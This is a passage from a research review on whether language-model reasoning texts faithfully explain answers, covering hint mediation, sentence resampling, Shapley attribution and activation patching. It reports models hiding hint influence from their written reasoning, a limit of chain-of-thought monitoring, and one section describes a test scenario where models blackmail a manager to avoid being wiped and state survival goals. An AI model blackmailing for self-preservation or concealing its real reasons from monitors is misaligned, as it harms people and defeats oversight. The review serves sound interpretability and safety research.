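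The measured rate of acknowledgement depends on how researchers define it and where they look for it. In cases where the hint was a professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 97.3% with a keyword search backed up by three other language models. By a rough keyword count, the tested models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking sections but only about 28.6% of their visible answers.

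How often reasoning texts mention a hint does not show whether the hint changed the answer through the text or in some other way. Many researchers nonetheless call a text unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the text does not mention it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) examines whether a hint can affect a model's answer through reasoning text that never mentions the hint. One question was whether a coin can be transported along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model wrote that mercury's high viscosity would slow the coin, which would probably sink, and answered no. When told that a Stanford professor thought the answer was yes, the model wrote that mercury has very low viscosity and would carry the coin along, and answered yes without mentioning the professor. The hint may have acted entirely through the new claims about mercury.

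They used three kinds of hint:

- **Professor:** the prompt names the option that a Stanford professor supposedly favours.
- **Metadata:** the prompt contains the suggested answer in computer-readable tags.
- **Black squares:** squares mark the correct options in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question.

The study's main tests used two small Llama 3 models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 4B on three sets of fairly easy questions. In about 80% or more of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the judge found no statement that the hint had influenced the answer. Parts of the study were repeated on Llama 3.3 70B and on Qwen3-32B with thinking turned on.

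For the mediation analysis, Y is the probability of the hinted option. Zaman and Srivastava measure the direct effect by adding the hint to the question while keeping the reasoning written without it. They measure the indirect effect by leaving the question without the hint and inserting the reasoning written with it. They use reasoning texts that don't mention the hint. They plot both effects, which shows which was larger, but don't calculate the share that passes through the reasoning.

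With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three small models on all three tasks. Neither effect was consistently larger than the other. The direct effect was larger for Gemma on two tasks, and the indirect effect was larger for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two. The direct effect was usually larger with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect with the black squares. This makes sense because the metadata gives the model an answer to copy, while the squares are easy to overlook.

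Qwen3-32B was unusual in that its indirect effect with the metadata hint was negative on both tasks. The reasoning it wrote with the hint made the hinted option less likely when placed after the question without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that such models' reasoning may counteract a hint. If so, the direct effect must have outweighed the effect of the reasoning whenever the model chose the hinted option.

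In a deletion test, Zaman and Srivastava left the hint in the prompt, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and measured the percentage of answers that changed. The table covers the science questions of OpenbookQA and includes only texts in which the judge had found no acknowledgement of the hint.

| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 of 233 (15%) | 39 of 484 (8%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
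| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 of 54 (30%) | 13 of 36 (36%) | 21 of 39 (54%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15 of 120 (13%) | 1 of 471 (0.2%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 of 55 (56%) | 36 of 146 (25%) | 47 of 65 (72%) |

The answers depended on the reasoning most with the black squares and, in three of the four models, least with the metadata hint. This agrees with the mediation results. When Llama 3.3 70B followed the metadata hint, it almost never needed its reasoning to do so, so its reasoning texts that don't mention the hint may well explain an answer that was already settled.

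The results for the black squares are less reliable than they look because those hints changed few answers. On 2,376 ARC-Easy questions, Gemma switched to the hinted option 2,282 times with metadata but only 69 times with squares. Almost any addition to a prompt can change the wording of the reasoning and occasionally the answer, and some of the changed answers will match the hinted option by chance. These cases would show a large indirect effect even if the squares had no influence. Repeating the test with irrelevant marks would show how common they are.

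Copying may also inflate the indirect effects. Zaman and Srivastava print several reasoning texts that end by naming the chosen option, as in the mercury example, and they don't mention removing such sentences before exchanging the texts. Copying would also make direct effects look smaller, because the old reasoning ends by naming a different option. The strong direct effect of the metadata hint is therefore especially convincing.

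Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many reasoning texts that don't mention the hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They sampled 128 responses per question, kept those that gave the hinted answer, and estimated the chance that at least one of k such responses mentions the hint. For Gemma with the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% at k = 16. With the other two hints, the chance hardly rose with k in the small models.

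This is weak evidence about any particular reasoning text that doesn't mention the hint. The chance of finding at least one mention cannot fall as k grows. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses would have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but someone reading a single response would usually find no mention of it. The different results for the three hints are more informative, since they suggest that the models readily name a person's opinion as a reason but seldom name a tag or a square.

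The judge was also unreliable. It agreed with human labels in 80% of cases, but it found only 31% of the acknowledgements that people found, and only 36% of those it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the deletion test on texts that contained no hint-related words and got similar results.

The mediation results are good evidence that a hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint, although a text like the one about mercury still does not fully explain the answer.

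### Direct effects at successive points

The size of a direct effect also depends on when the model has to answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect along the whole reasoning text. Given a patient's record, Qwen3-8B had to choose one of ten thyroid diagnoses. The researchers studied two items in the record: the patient's sex, and whether there was a query about the use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. An item's total effect is how much including it in the record changes the probability of the correct diagnosis.

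To measure the direct effect, they took reasoning that the model had written without the item in the record and cut it off at 20 evenly spaced points. At each point they ended the thinking, added "The final answer is:" and measured the probability of the correct diagnosis. They then added the item to the record and measured the probability again with the same reasoning.

The direct effect was close to zero at the start of the reasoning, rose in the middle and returned to almost zero at the end. At the start, the model had not reasoned enough to reach the diagnosis, whether or not the record included the item. By the end, the text usually stated an answer, which the model could repeat whatever the record contained. Measuring only at the end of the reasoning would therefore make almost any direct effect look small.

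Bürger and colleagues instead used the earliest point in each text after which the model's most probable answer no longer changed. At that point, the average direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and about 14% for the thyroxine query. The model evidently could not add most of either item's influence after that point.

The remaining 93% and 86% do not measure how much of the effect passed through the reasoning text, because the model had only a single step to use the new item and the test would miss any direct influence that takes longer to work out. The averages also come from only 13 patients for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query, all with the same diagnosis.

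### Reusing the text or the internal state

In those measurements, Bürger and colleagues kept the words of the reasoning text fixed and also reused the internal states that the model had stored for them in the run without the item. A model stores internal states for every token it reads, and each state depends on everything that came before. The same reasoning therefore produces different states when it follows a different question. Without the reuse, information about the patient's sex could enter the states for the reasoning text even if no word in that text had changed.

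They also ran a version that reused only the words of the reasoning and let the model compute new internal states. The direct effect rose from 14% to 22% of the total effect for the thyroxine query, but only from 7% to 8% for sex. So about 8% of the thyroxine query's total effect seems to have passed through the internal states without changing the text.

Those 8 points belong to the direct effect if R is only the text, and to the indirect effect if R includes the stored states. Using only the text is better for learning what reading or editing the reasoning can achieve, while including the states is better for learning *when* the model uses the item. Zaman and Srivastava exchange only texts, so any influence of a hint through the stored states counts as direct in their results. Researchers can also exchange internal states alone and calculate mediation scores from that.

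### Mismatched questions and reasoning

Measuring any of these effects requires at least one pairing of question and reasoning that would rarely occur naturally. If the altered question contains 80 single raspberries and the reasoning adds 67, the model may respond to the contradiction by starting again, as GPT-4 did in Paul and colleagues' tests. The result is then little evidence of what the model does when the question and reasoning agree. This is less of a problem when the reasoning never mentions a hint, because text like the mercury example fits the plain question as well as the hinted one. That also helps in experiments like those in *Thought Branches*, which move hinted reasoning into an unhinted prompt.

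Models sometimes follow the reasoning text even when it contradicts the prompt. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents that move log files, some of which are locked. It used pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning within each pair. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history changed whether the agent moved the file in at most two of 114 pairs for Qwen3-8B and at most two of 104 for Qwen3.5-9B.

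The history still shifted the probability of the command to move the file, so the direct effect was close to zero when measured in actions but not when measured in probabilities. The two measures are therefore not interchangeable.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* avoids mismatched pairs by blocking part of the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens. One measure is how much the distribution of answers shifts when the answer cannot draw directly on the prompt, and another is how much it shifts when the answer cannot draw on the reasoning. With P for the prompt, C for the reasoning and A for the answer, they are

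D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)) and D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The first measure does not isolate the text completely, because the stored states for the reasoning can still contain information from the prompt.

The paper checked these measures on cases where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of them, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did so in 54.3%. The paper therefore predicted that Qwen3-8B would depend more on its reasoning, but blocking the reasoning shifted Qwen3-8B's answers less than the other model's. The paper concludes that the second measure is unreliable. The measure may be right, though, because the hint was still in the prompt, and a model that openly follows the hint could get the same answer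 from the prompt without its reasoning.

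## Measuring the effect of single sentences by resampling

If a model answers the raspberry question 100 times at a temperature above zero, it will write many different reasoning texts. In one it multiplies 6 by 20 immediately, in another it restates the problem first, and in a third it says its calculation may be wrong and starts again. Each sentence is one of several the model could have written at that point. To measure a sentence's effect, a researcher can keep the text before it, let the model continue from there many times, and compare the answers with those the model gives when the sentence is kept. Exchanging whole texts, as in mediation analysis, does not show which sentences changed the answer.

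Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, turned this into a measure. For each sentence S, the model continues 100 times from the text that ends with S. It also continues 100 times from the text just before S, and so writes a replacement, T. Often T only rewords S, which reveals little about the effect of S, so they keep only the runs in which T differs from S in meaning. The importance of S is

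D(p(A | T, where T is unlike S) ‖ p(A | S)),

where A is the final answer and D(P ‖ Q), again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all answers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model answers 187 in 90% of runs and 197 in 10% when S is present. When a dissimilar sentence replaces S, the model answers 187 in 60% of runs and 197 in 40%. The importance of S is then 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. The measure is never negative, so it would also be positive if S made the wrong answer more likely. Even if S had no effect, chance differences between two samples of 100 runs would give an importance of about 0.01 on average, provided both answers were common.

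### Which sentences matter

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They chose ten competition problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. These averaged 144 sentences. A language model sorted the sentences by function, and the researchers ignored sentences that came after the answer was practically settled.

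Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had more effect on the answer than sentences that recalled facts or calculated, although calculations were the most common type and made up 32.7% of sentences. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits, which overlooks a leading zero. Then, in sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal first. The share of continuations that reached the correct answer of 19 bits rose sharply at that sentence.

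With early answering, the ranking changed and calculations had the largest effect. The two results are compatible because a calculation supplies a number that the model can use immediately, while a plan determines which calculations it makes later. Early answering did not detect the effect of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the conversion.

A sentence can score low under resampling even if the model needs it. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a correct answer from 128 continuations of each partial text in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*. They point out that if a step leaves this probability unchanged, the model can reliably produce the step by itself, but may still have to write it down, as with a long multiplication. Resampling measures how much the answer depends on the model writing this sentence rather than an alternative. In the raspberry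 problem, "6 × 20 = 120" could score zero because the model always writes it, even if it always uses the 120.

Bogdan and colleagues also measured links between sentences by how much one sentence changes the chance that a particular later one appears. In a problem about printing page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. As a check, they blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how far the token probabilities in each later sentence shifted. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 texts, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. These correlations give some support to the overall pattern of links but little to any individual link.

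### Content that comes back

A model may restate a deleted idea two lines later, which makes a single deletion seem to have little effect. *Thought Branches*, a follow-up by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (ICLR 2026), therefore measures a sentence's *resilience*. The researchers resample the text from that sentence onward and search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there. Resilience is the number of rounds until no close match appears.

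They then calculate a stricter importance, from runs in which neither the replacement nor any later sentence resembles the original:

D(p(A | no sentence from position i onwards resembles S) ‖ p(A | S)),

where i is the position of S.

The researchers applied both measures to a test scenario from Anthropic in which the model plays Alex, an e-mail assistant at a consulting firm. Alex reads that Kyle, a manager, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. For each of four open reasoning models, they took 20 texts that led to blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

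Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. They scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the stricter measure of importance, clearly lower than plans. On the simpler measure, all types of sentence had looked about equally important. The researchers conclude that the stated motive is more an after-the-fact justification for the blackmail than a cause of it. They call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation plays a part inside the model.

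That caution is right, because the prompt supplies the motive even after the sentence is deleted. It still contains the e-mails announcing the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. The experiment is fair evidence that *stating* the motive adds little to what the prompt already contains.

The scores of 0.001 to 0.003 are also below the 0.01 that chance alone would produce in samples of 100 runs when two outcomes are both common. Either the estimates combine many more runs, or nearly all runs ended the same way whichever sentence the model wrote. If nearly all runs ended the same way, the model may have been so close to a decision at those points that no sentence could have changed the outcome much.

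The high score for plans is less reliable, because the stricter measure selects runs by what the model writes later. Suppose that half of all continuations turn towards blackmail, and that exactly those contain a plan to threaten Kyle. Keeping only the runs without such a plan then excludes every run that turned towards blackmail, even if writing the plan down has no effect on what the model does. Comparing replacements at a single position avoids this problem, because the model writes them before the rest of the text.

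### When two sentences count as the same

Both studies convert sentences into vectors with an embedding model and compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. *Thought Anchors* counts a replacement as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median for all pairs of originals and replacements. About half of the replacements therefore count as different, regardless of how much their meanings differ from the originals. *Thought Branches* also uses the median, but with another embedding model, so the two cut-offs may differ.

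According to *Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026), a general-purpose embedding model may assign a similarity of about 0.85 to two sentences that differ in their numbers. "6 × 20 = 206" could then count as the same sentence as "6 × 20 = 120". The measure would discard the replacements that test whether the number matters, which could make calculations look less important than they are.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) used the same embedding model as *Thought Anchors* to find repeated steps. It tried 21 similarity thresholds and chose 0.85, because thresholds that were too low matched sentences that were not repeats. When measuring resilience, a threshold that is too low makes content seem to return when it has not, while one that is too high counts a rewording as a removal. Results at several thresholds would show how much the measured resilience depends on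 this choice.

The effect of a calculation is also hard to measure. The preceding text often leaves the model little else to write, so few of the resampled sentences differ from the original. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ. But small samples tend to inflate the divergence, so this noise probably isn't why calculations scored low.

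### On-policy and off-policy edits

An edit is *on-policy* if it inserts text that the model could plausibly have written at that point, and *off-policy* if not. *Thought Branches* compares the two by inserting sentences meant to discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different context. For the on-policy edits, the researchers sampled candidates from the model at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

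Most off-policy sentences barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, but some resampled sentences reduced them to zero. The researchers also classified the text just after each insertion, including in a separate test on mathematics problems. The table shows, in percent, how often the model ignored the inserted sentence and how often it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

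| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: new plan | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| From another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

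In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others, but resampled sentences changed their plans only slightly more often. In mathematics, the models ignored resampled sentences most often, and handwritten sentences changed the plan most often. Resampled sentences still caused the largest local changes on average, scoring 3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. The researchers accept that the advantage of resampled sentences may vary by domain.

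In a talk on *Thought Branches*, the researchers attributed the weak off-policy results to error correction, in which the model treats an inserted sentence as irrelevant or not its own and overrides it. Sentences from the same model in other contexts did no better than handwritten ones, so a familiar style is evidently not enough. When the researchers had an agent build sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, the effects were still weaker than with resampling, so a high probability is evidently not enough either.

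A larger effect does not by itself make resampling the better intervention. Choosing among the model's own samples does intervene on the sentence, because everything the model writes next depends only on the text so far. But the chosen sentence may add more than the intended meaning. One handwritten doubt was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." One resampled doubt, "However, that's speculative", came right after the idea that Kyle's lover might have his passcode and cast doubt on that specific idea. The difference in effect could come from how specific the objection is rather than from who wrote it. Using equally specific handwritten objections would make the comparison fairer.

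Resampling also works only for sentences that the model might write itself, such as its stated motives, so it cannot measure the effect of errors like "6 × 20 = 206".

### Moving hinted reasoning to a prompt without the hint

*Thought Branches* also traces how a hint acts through reasoning that never mentions it. The researchers added a remark to general-knowledge questions saying that a professor favours a wrong option. They ran the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model 100 times with and without the remark, and found 40 questions on which the remark made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added the first sentence of that reasoning, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first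 three, and so on.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. The model without the hint did not simply reject the transplanted reasoning. The researchers describe this as "nudged" reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. Across all the texts they collected, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

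Part of the rise would occur without any hint. Bachmann and colleagues prove that in texts selected because they end in the correct answer, the average probability of that answer never falls as the text grows. The same reasoning applies to texts selected for a wrong answer, but only roughly here, because the model wrote them under a different prompt. The curves must also end high because the text has normally stated its answer by then. Texts that reached the same wrong option without a hint would be a useful control. The gradual shape is still good evidence against a single pivotal sentence, and the lower frequency of "Wait" does not depend on the selected texts.

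The same paper applies a form of resampling that takes less compute to job applications. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. The researchers generated 500 texts for each of eight résumés and each of four names. They then resampled one continuation from every sentence and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Reminders that the question was only whether to interview raised the acceptance rate by up to 7.5 percentage points.

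Smaller effects are less dependable. The paper includes descriptions of a candidate as overqualified among the sentences that most encouraged refusal, but its tables list "So maybe he's overqualified" among the most favourable sentences for four of the eight résumés, with effects of 1.0 to 1.3 points each.

### Steps that can replace each other

A text may contain two steps, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Suppose the model multiplies 6 by 20 and adds 67 to get 187, then checks the result by adding six twenties and 67. The table gives made-up probabilities that the model answers 187 when one or both steps contain altered numbers. The last column describes a text in which both steps are necessary.

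| Steps left intact | Either step suffices | Both steps are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If either of two steps is enough to produce the answer, altering only one has no effect. A researcher who tested the steps one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although together they raise the answer's probability by 0.80. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully deal with such cases.

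In an early study, *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, Gao (2023) first changed one number in GPT-4's solutions to grade-school word problems by up to 3 and let the model continue. In 68% of the cases that had originally been correct, the error did not carry through to the answer. The rate was 65% for problems that GPT-4 could not solve without reasoning, so an ability to answer the whole problem at once does not explain the recoveries. The model could still have reworked the altered step as it continued.

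Gao then calculated Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A step's Shapley value is the amount it adds when the steps are restored one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. If either step alone is enough, the one restored first adds 0.80 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 0.40. If a model takes a vote among three numbers in its text, each number receives a third of the credit.

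Gao computes Shapley values without rearranging the text. The orderings in the calculation are only a way of averaging over which numbers are visible and which are replaced with underscores, so a commenter's objection that Shapley values assume the parts can come in any order, which does not fit language, does not apply. The number of combinations is a more serious obstacle because it doubles with every added step, reaching 1,024 at ten steps, so Gao attributed credit only to numbers. In one example text, the credit was spread more widely in more capable models, but one example is too little to establish a trend. Xin, Shen and colleagues later used a sampling method in *SalaMAnder* to apply Shapley values to mathematical expressions in worked examples.

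### The true-thinking score

In October 2025, Zhao and colleagues proposed a score that tests each step in just two contexts. In the intact context, all earlier steps stay as the model wrote them. In the disturbed context, every number in them shifts by 1 to 3. In both, the researchers compare the original step with an altered version, whose numbers shift in the same way. If a step contains no numbers, they delete it. Let y* be the answer the model gives after its full reasoning. The effect of step s in context c is

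E(c) = P(y* | c, original s) − P(y* | c, altered s),

and the true-thinking score is

½ × (|E(intact)| + |E(disturbed)|).

Altering a step in the intact context tests whether the step is necessary when everything before it is available. Altering it in the disturbed context tests whether the step can lead to the answer with little support. If either of the two raspberry steps suffices, altering the second changes nothing in the intact context but lowers the probability by 0.80 in the disturbed one, so its score is 0.40. If both are necessary, the 0.80 drop occurs in the intact context instead, and the score is again 0.40. The combined score therefore detects both kinds of influence, but only the separate effects distinguish them.

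With only two steps, the second step's score in these examples equals its Shapley value. In longer texts, the score can miss a step's contribution. Suppose there are three steps and any two of them suffice. Altering the last step changes nothing if the other two are both intact or both disturbed, so its score is zero. But its Shapley value is a third of 0.80, or about 0.27.

Zhao and colleagues call steps with almost no effect "decorative". On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. For a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, the mean score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Some steps that appeared to check earlier work had almost no effect. In a trigonometry problem, altering one of them changed the probability of the answer by less than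 one part in a billion in either context.

"Decorative" is too strong for these results, because the model has to answer immediately after the step. A plan that would shape the next 20 sentences has had no chance to affect the answer, so the score will tend to be low for the sentences that resampling found most important. This fits the finding that later steps score higher on average. A strong model may also recover the answer from the question in the disturbed context.

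The score does identify text that a model can answer without. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. After they trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened texts, its reasoning on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper reports a 66% reduction, but a drop from 732 to 488 is a reduction of one third.

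Some direct evidence supports using both contexts. Zhao and colleagues used high- and low-scoring steps to find a direction in the model's internal activations that controls whether the model uses a step. In one test, pushing the activations along this direction changed 38.0% of answers when the scores came from both contexts, compared with 10.0% when they came from the intact context alone. In a second test, the figures were 62.5% and 41.6%.

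### Attribution without new text

Resampling a single reasoning text of 144 sentences takes roughly 30 million tokens, because the model writes 100 continuations for each sentence and has, on average, half the text still to write each time. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, offers a method called AttriCoT that needs less computation. It removes one sentence at a time, from the question or the reasoning, and measures how much less probable each later sentence becomes. The model only reads existing text, so the method needs one run per sentence. A linear model then gives every earlier sentence a weight for every later one.

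The researchers tested the weights by removing the sentences rated most important and measuring how far the probability of the later text fell. On grade-school word problems, the fall was 3–19% larger for AttriCoT than for the better version of the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors*, depending on the model. On logic puzzles, the two methods were nearly equal for three of the four models. The test favours AttriCoT somewhat, because it measures the same quantity that AttriCoT uses to set its weights. The weights also suggest that models draw on the question heavily at the start, less as their reasoning develops, and more again in the middle or later part, which the researchers interpret as checking.

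AttriCoT measures how much a sentence supports the text that followed it, but unlike resampling, it doesn't show what the model would have written instead. Removing one sentence at a time can also miss a sentence's effect when another sentence can replace it. A variant also removes random pairs, as many as there are sentences, but this improved the results only slightly. A text of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs, so the variant would test about 2% of them and usually miss the pair that matters.

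## Changing the model's internal activations

Removing or resampling a sentence changes the words the model reads. Researchers can also keep the words and change the numbers the model computes from them, as Brauer and colleagues did when they copied the internal states at rows of dots from one question to another. This method, activation patching, can test whether the content of a stated step affects the answer, and at what stage of the computation the model reads it.

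### Layers, positions and patches

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B, for example, has 36. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to the list. The list as it stands after a given layer is the token's activation, or internal state, at that layer. Every activation therefore has two coordinates, a position in the text and a layer. If h(i, ℓ) is the state at position i after layer ℓ, then

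h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ − 1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ).

The term a is what attention brings in from the previous layer's states at position i and the positions before it. The term m is the result of a further calculation on position i alone. After the last layer, the model uses the state at the last position to choose the next token.

Patching uses two runs. In the raspberry problem, the source run could have 25 fruit per cluster, so that the model writes "6 × 25 = 150". The target run has the original question and the original text, "6 × 20 = 120". The researcher replaces the target run's state at the 120, in one layer, with the source run's state at the 150, and the model computes everything after that as usual. The text still contains 120. If the answer changes from 187 to 217, the model took the number from that position. If the answer stays at 187, the model may have calculated it from the question,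 or later positions may have received information about the 120 from a layer below the patch.

Editing the text changes a word for every layer, so it cannot show which layers use that word. It also puts a false statement in the text, which the model may notice and correct. Some positions, such as line breaks, have no content to edit. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), researchers took activations from a run with a different prompt and patched them into the line breaks, other whitespace and punctuation in two models' responses. They also patched the question. The patches shifted the output towards that of the other run about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patches at random positions did. In Gemma-4-E4B, patching the whitespace had a larger effect than patching the question.

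### Patching a stated step

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane predict the result of every patch. Their prompts list facts about invented words, which the model cannot know from training, and ask it to chain two to six of these facts together. For example, Tavil's mentor might be Grunkum, and Grunkum's neighbour might be Sorv. When asked for the neighbour of Tavil's mentor, the model should write Grunkum as step 1 and Sorv as step 2, then answer Sorv. In the counterfactual version, Tavil's mentor is Pelda. Pelda's neighbour in the original list is Miska, so a model that takes Pelda from step 1 should answer Miska.

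They wrote 50 problems of each length and kept only the runs in which the model answered correctly and in the exact format. For Qwen3-4B, this left 224 of 250 runs. For each step, they ran the counterfactual version, stored the states at the new word, and used them to replace the states at the old word in a single layer of the original run. The model then wrote the rest of the chain.

With the patch at layer 8, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of 851 cases, compared with 11.3% when the same states were patched into a random position outside the steps. The effect disappeared by layer 20, probably because information from the step had already reached later tokens in lower layers.

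Three further controls help to interpret the 76.9%:

- **Patching the fact in the prompt:** The model then wrote all its reasoning again and gave the predicted answer in 83% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat this as the highest rate a patch could achieve.
- **Patching after the answer:** No answers changed, as expected.
- **Patching in a word from another problem:** The word did not appear in the list of facts, and the model gave it as the answer in only 1–15% of cases. The model was therefore not simply repeating whatever the patch contained.

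The paper reports that the stated steps carry about 96% of the achievable effect, although 76.9 divided by 83 is about 93%. Either figure is strong evidence that the model usually based its next step on the one it had just written. But the last step in each chain names the answer, so in about a quarter of the cases the model could give the predicted answer by copying.

### Does text editing overstate the effect?

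Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also replaced the word in the text itself, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model then gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of 873 cases. The table compares the two methods on the 851 cases with a patch. The paper reports the counts of 111 and 14, and the other counts in the table are calculated from its percentages.

| | Text edit gives predicted answer | Text edit does not | Total |
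|---|---|---|---|
| Patch gives predicted answer | 640 | 14 | 654 |
| Patch does not | 111 | 86 | 197 |
| Total | 751 | 100 | 851 |

The cases where both methods agree cancel out, so the gap is (111 − 14) ÷ 851, or 11.4 percentage points. By chance alone, the 125 disagreements would split about evenly.

The paper concludes that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its steps, because a model may follow an edited word by rereading it. But rereading is also how a model would normally use its own step. Both methods leave everything before the step unchanged and let the model rewrite everything after it, so they differ only in what the model can read at the step itself.

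A text edit removes the original word from every layer, but a patch at layer 8 leaves it in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. A patch also loses part of a word when the old and new words have different numbers of tokens. If the lengths matched, a patch below the first layer would be identical to a text edit and have the same success rate. The supposed maximum for patching, 83%, is lower than the 88.2% for text editing, which also suggests that patches miss part of the effect.

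Patching at one layer therefore probably understates the effect. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating text-editing scores as upper bounds, but their data better support treating single-layer patching scores as lower bounds. Patching the step in all layers at once would help to test this.

The gap between the success rates for text editing and patching narrowed from 20.2 points for two-step chains to 6.6 points for six-step chains because the rate for text editing fell from at least 95% to at most 86%. The paper takes the narrowing as a sign that text editing misleads most on easy problems, but the rate for patching stayed between 75% and 79% at every length.

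The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer in 54.8% of cases with patching at its best middle layer and in 67.6% with text editing. With patching, the rate fell from 68.4% on two-step chains to 29.7% on six-step chains. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the model's stated reasoning becomes mere narration as problems get harder. However, the text-editing rate was only 9 to 19 points higher throughout, so it must have fallen steeply too.

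A simpler explanation is that the small model often makes mistakes in the remaining lookups. It solved only 120 of the 250 original problems in the required format, and a mistake after the patch is scored the same as ignoring the patched step. The decline is therefore weak evidence that the model stopped using its steps.

### The CoT Mediation Index

In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) overwrite the states at the reasoning text with states from a run on a prompt without reasoning. They measure how much less probable the reference answer becomes, and do not predict a new answer. As a control, they overwrite the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning and average the result over several draws.

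If Δcot is the fall in the answer's log-probability after the first intervention and Δctrl is the average fall after the second, the index for a layer is

CMI = max(0, Δcot − Δctrl) ÷ (Δcot + Δctrl).

A rise in probability counts as a fall of zero. To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, the researchers set the index to zero if the sum is below 0.0001, and they never let the denominator go below 0.001. Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and falls of 0.006 and 0.002 also give 0.5. The index therefore measures how specific an effect is to the reasoning positions, not how large it is.

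The table shows the average over all layers for six of the 11 models, on 20 questions from StrategyQA. A layer is active if its index is above zero.

| Model | Mean index | Active layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 27.03 |
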